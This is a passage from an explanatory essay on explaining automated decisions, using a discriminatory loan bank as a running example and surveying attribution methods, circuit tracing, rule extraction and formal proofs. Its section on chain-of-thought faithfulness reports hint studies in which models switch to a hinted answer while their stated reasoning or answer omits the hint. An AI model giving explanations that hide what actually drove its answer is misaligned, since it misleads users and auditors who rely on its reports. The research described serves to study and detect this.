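Most discrimination is less blatant, and then statistics may be the only evidence. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of otherwise similar women. Every refused woman might receive a plausible explanation, and none of the explanations would reveal the difference. The number of cases matters here. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for the difference is

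1.96 × √( 0.6 × 0.4 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n )

where n is the number of applicants in each group. With 100 men and 100 women, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so a gap of ten could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, it is about four points, and chance becomes a very unlikely explanation. SHAP scores, too, are better evidence of discrimination when they come from many applicants, as Bauer and colleagues point out.

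An auditor cannot settle every individual complaint with group statistics. Huang and Grote point out that a model can discriminate against one person even if it performs equally well for two groups, and that it can harm a group without harming every member. The auditor also has to decide which applicants count as similar. If the lender marks people down for gaps in their work history, and this rule mostly excludes women, comparing only men and women with the same gaps could hide that effect. The auditor cannot determine from the data whether the lender is justified in using the rule.

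### Somebody who has to answer

Somebody still has to respond to the evidence from logs and statistics. Brandes quotes Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A program that generates explanations cannot be an actor in this sense, because it cannot face consequences if its explanations are misleading.

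Brandes also cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who suggests that English law may have to give officials a way to prove that they made a decision themselves instead of simply approving a program's output. A bank could likewise have a named officer sign a statement of the actual reason for each refusal at the time. Others could then test Górski's justification against the log, the model and the bank's treatment of other applicants. An officer who signed a letter giving Alice's credit as the reason would have to explain why the bank had never asked for her credit report.

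## What carries over to large language models?

Suppose the Old Boys' Club Bank drops its fixed procedure and has a large language model read each applicant's letter and draft a decision for the officer to sign. Methods designed for tables are hard to apply here. The model's input is a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the Shapley formula would have to cover 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets of a 500-token letter. Sampling can make that number manageable, but single tokens are poor features. If the software deletes "never" from "I have never missed a payment", it compares Alice with a worse borrower, and a score for a fragment such as "ing" is no use to her.

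A logical explanation guarantees that the decision stays the same, but a language model can word a refusal in many ways, so somebody has to define which texts count as the same decision. Researchers often reduce the text to one number, such as how much more likely the model is to write "refuse" than "approve" as its next word. SHAP can explain that number but not the rest of the text.

No short rule can describe a system that both assesses loans and translates contracts. Proofs are no easier, since they are already difficult to compute for image networks smaller than GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters that researchers still study because it is small. Much of the research has therefore shifted from studying the input words to studying what happens inside the model.

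### Scores for internal features

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 Small. The individual numbers rarely mean anything, because the model uses each one for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a much larger dictionary:

internal state ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + constant

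Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and its f is how active that pattern is at the moment. Most f's are zero. Researchers also call these patterns features, so "internal feature" is the clearer term here. They usually label a pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most. If those texts all mention Canadian cities, the label is "Canadian city".

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions find the internal features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, a dictionary of 32,768 internal features from one layer, and sentences from film reviews. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive sentences from negative ones using the internal features. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient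 method to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

Next they changed the language model's internal features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. If the scores are faithful, high-scoring features should have large effects, and features with positive scores should have positive effects. The table gives the correlations across 116 features.

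| Probe | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Simple gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | The probe's own weights | −0.01 | none |

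Xie and Al-Moubayed used a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests, and only four of the eleven results, the starred ones, passed. The paper counts six of fifteen because it lists the first row three times, once for each of three methods that are mathematically identical for a linear probe. Even the starred correlations for SHAP are weak, and SHAP did not help predict the direction of an effect.

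For the neural probe, the correlations among SHAP and the two gradient methods were much higher, from 0.42 to 0.80. An engineer who ran all three and got similar rankings might take this as confirmation, but the rankings did not agree with the measured effects.

In a further test, the researchers edited 100 sentences. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP ranked internal features that had changed above those that had not in 79 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52 per cent. They suspect that a deletion changes many internal features slightly but none noticeably.

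The experiment may understate how well SHAP works, because SHAP explained the probes while the interventions acted on the language model. A probe can pick up an internal feature that correlates with sentiment even if the language model doesn't use it to choose the next word. SHAP's scores would then be accurate for the probe but not for the model, and for the linear probe they were exact. The weak correlations may partly reflect how poorly a probe represents the model. They also come from one small model, one layer and one task.

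### Tracing a mechanism and altering it

Researchers who want causes look for a mechanism, meaning a chain of internal features that leads from the prompt to the answer. One method, circuit tracing, works roughly like this:

1. Build a replacement model that imitates the original but does much of its calculation with sparse internal features.
2. Run it on one prompt and record which internal features are active.
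3. Draw an arrow from each internal feature to those it influences.
4. Group internal features with related meanings, so that a person can read the graph.
5. Alter a group inside the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The weight of an arrow is simple to calculate. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* gives it, in a 2026 paper of that name, as

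weight = activity of the source × its linear influence on the target

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated internal features for Texas. Together with features that promote the name of a capital, these promoted "Austin". A weaker route led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

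To test this hypothesis, the researchers left the prompt as it was, suppressed the Texas group and put in the internal features for California. The model answered "Sacramento". This shows that an intermediate step affected the answer, which is the kind of evidence that was missing for Alice's refusal. If the model had simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the features should not have made it answer with the capital of California.

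Step 4 used to take people a long time. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the descriptions of internal features to another language model and asked it to form the groups. On 100 prompts about capitals that needed the same two steps, it produced a group for the intermediate step in 97. By automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as those made by people. The team then annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. Step 5 is still needed to establish whether the model relies on a group such as "Texas".

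Interventions take a lot of compute. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that components can interact, so a complete causal account of n components would require intervening on every combination of them, or 2ⁿ runs of the model. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have therefore turned to gradients as an approximation that takes less compute, but gradients can be unreliable predictors of what an intervention would do.

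The problem of the two banks also applies to features inside the network. Researchers generally find these features by observing when they are active, and then use them to change the model's behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues that observing when a feature is active does not establish what changing it will do, since two models can match on every observation made so far and still respond differently to an untried change.

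Attribution graphs also leave out part of the mechanism. The standard graphs take the attention pattern as given, so they can show that the model used the word "Dallas" but not why that word received so much weight. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a bank could not promise every applicant this kind of explanation.

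### How much do extracted rules cover?

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe attention itself with rules. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, each of which combines information from different positions in the text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head and looked for rules that predict when an internal feature becomes active. They found three kinds:

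- A skip-gram rule needs one item somewhere before another. If a Canadian city comes before "speaks", for example, promote "English".
- An absence rule blocks this. If the city is Montreal, suppress "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One internal feature tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times.

To find the rules, the program scores pairs of items by how strongly the second directs attention to the first and how strongly the first then promotes the internal feature. It scores 10,000 pairs for each feature and keeps the most important. The resulting description predicts that the feature is active if any of the kept pairs occurs in the text.

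About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most of the internal features well, and some needed far fewer. One first-layer feature was active mainly when "If" came before "then". Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules described them less well.

Exceptions were common. One internal feature seemed to mark the end of a web address, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppressed it. Someone who looked only at the texts that activated the feature most would miss this exception, because it occurs in texts where the feature is suppressed. Friedman and colleagues are inconsistent about how many skip-gram features have such an exception, putting the share at over a quarter, over a third and a majority in different parts of the paper. Even at the lowest figure, a list of positive rules is often incomplete.

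The coverage is narrower than it sounds, because the rules predict only whether one internal feature in one head is active, not what the model will write. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 random texts that did not activate it, and left out the cases in between. At 100 rules per feature, the sample of 100 features from each head would alone need 1.44 million rules, which is more than anyone could read, even though GPT-2 Small is a tiny model.

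*WASD* (2026) looks for neurons whose activity is a sufficient condition for a particular output. This resembles an abductive explanation, with neurons in place of income and age. Someone still has to work out what the neurons represent before an applicant can understand the condition.

Rules work better when the task is narrow. If a language model only answers "approve" or "refuse", an engineer can treat it like any other black box and fit a rule-based surrogate to its decisions, as researchers have done with language models that act as judges. Like any surrogate, these rules only approximate the model, and they describe its behavior only in that one job.

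### The model's own reasons

A language model can also generate explanations of its own answers. Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer, and any of them will give reasons on request. These explanations are easier to obtain and read than any other kind. But the model generates them the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing in that process ensures that they match what determined the answer.

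Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, add a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and look for cases in which the model switches to B. The hint very probably caused the switch, so they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test like this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

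*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined models' reasoning separately from the answers that users see. It tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.3% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
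| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in almost 88 per cent of cases, but in their answers in only about a third. The share of cases where they mentioned it only in the reasoning varied widely between models, at 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. A customer who gets only the answer would therefore usually miss the hint, even though an engineer who can read the reasoning would usually see it.

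Some of the 11.8 per cent may be ordinary mistakes, where the hint had no influence for the model to mention. The study counted any wrong answer that matched the hint, and a model that ignored the hint and guessed wrongly on a question with four options would match it a third of the time. The stricter test largely avoids this problem by counting only answers that changed when the hint appeared.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, a loan officer whose manager remarks that an application looks fine may look harder for good points, find three, and approve the loan because of them. Her report would list the three points truthfully without mentioning the manager. Searching for the hint's words can also lead to the opposite error, since a model may mention the professor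 in a final check even though the remark had no effect on its reasoning.

The objection is right that an omission is different from a falsehood, but how much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The officer's report is good evidence of which facts supported the loan, but an auditor needs to know about the manager to understand why this applicant got a loan and a similar applicant didn't.

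One way to find out how a hint works is to interrupt the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples it by having the model continue many times from a chosen sentence and counting the answers. If the share of hinted answers jumps after one sentence, the hint probably acted there. If the share rises gradually throughout, the hint slightly biased every step. The hint might also have led the model into a bad argument that it would otherwise have rejected. Earlier studies, reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the reasoning.

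An auditor could use the hint test at the bank by taking the letter of a woman with good credit, changing the name and pronouns to a man's, and checking whether the recommendation changes. If it does, and the stated reasons never mention gender, they omit a factor that affected the recommendation. Alice's own letter would not work for this test, because a model that behaved like the old bank would refuse her either way.

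### Proving the answer instead

People may not need to know how a model found an answer to check whether it is correct. Mathematicians and programmers can have a model write a formal proof along with its answer, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) points out that it does not matter if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People have to trust the checker, which is small enough to examine carefully, but the model can remain a black box.

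Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest application to everyday software so far. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The starting point was fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Such a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The project turned the tests into statements of this form:

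for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

Like an abductive explanation, the statement holds for every possible input, but it describes the program that people will use, not the model that wrote the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 points at which the tests enter the libraries. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No one needs to read them. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

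In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote it with Claude in the proof language Lean, and it is 17.4 million lines long. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran most of the checks, said he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had encountered. He also said, "I have no understanding of the proof, and nobody does" (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026).

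In mathematics, certainty that a theorem is true usually comes with an understanding of why, but for the Riemann hypothesis mathematicians have the certainty and still have to work out the reasons from the code. Two months earlier, Claude had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes. Mathematicians could already learn why that theorem is true from Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof.

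### What a proof leaves open

A checker verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the one they meant. Of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in 2026, about 38 did not state the theorem claimed in the paper. Alpöge's proof is well protected against this error because Lean's shared library already contained a reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis before he started.

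Most of what software does has no such library of agreed statements. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. The guarantee for the 123 libraries assumes a single-threaded program on a simplified model of a particular processor and operating system, and the libraries may still give wrong results without crashing. Parts of the system outside the model can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes a test of a verified compression program that found a memory error in the Lean software that ran it.

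Often nobody has written the standard down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the implicit rules of how a program should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website may let a customer use the same voucher twice and still run without errors.

Most decisions about people are in this position. A program can check whether a bank divided Alice's debts by her income correctly, but it cannot prove that she will repay a loan, because that depends on what happens to her over the next five years. No formal standard determines whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a child is safe at home, which of two candidates would do a job better or whether an essay deserves a B+. Even where the bank has a precise rule, a language model applying it must first extract the facts from an applicant's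 letter, and no proof can settle whether "between contracts" in that letter means unemployed.

Some legal requirements can be written formally. A ban on using gender, for instance, might become

for every two applicants a and b who differ only in gender: f(a) = f(b)

The Old Boys' Club Bank fails this test, and a solver would return a man and a woman with good credit as the counterexample. A proof that a small model passes would protect women better than any number of individual explanations. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large language model that reads letters, and somebody would first have to define what it means for two letters to differ only in gender. The test also permits indirect discrimination, such as a rule about gaps in work history, so somebody has to decide whether to forbid that before attempting a proof.

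Another difference is that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the result certain even if we don't know how Claude found it, whereas Alice is objecting to how the model decided to refuse her. A checker can't settle her complaint, because it would accept a valid argument for the refusal even if that argument was not the model's real reason.
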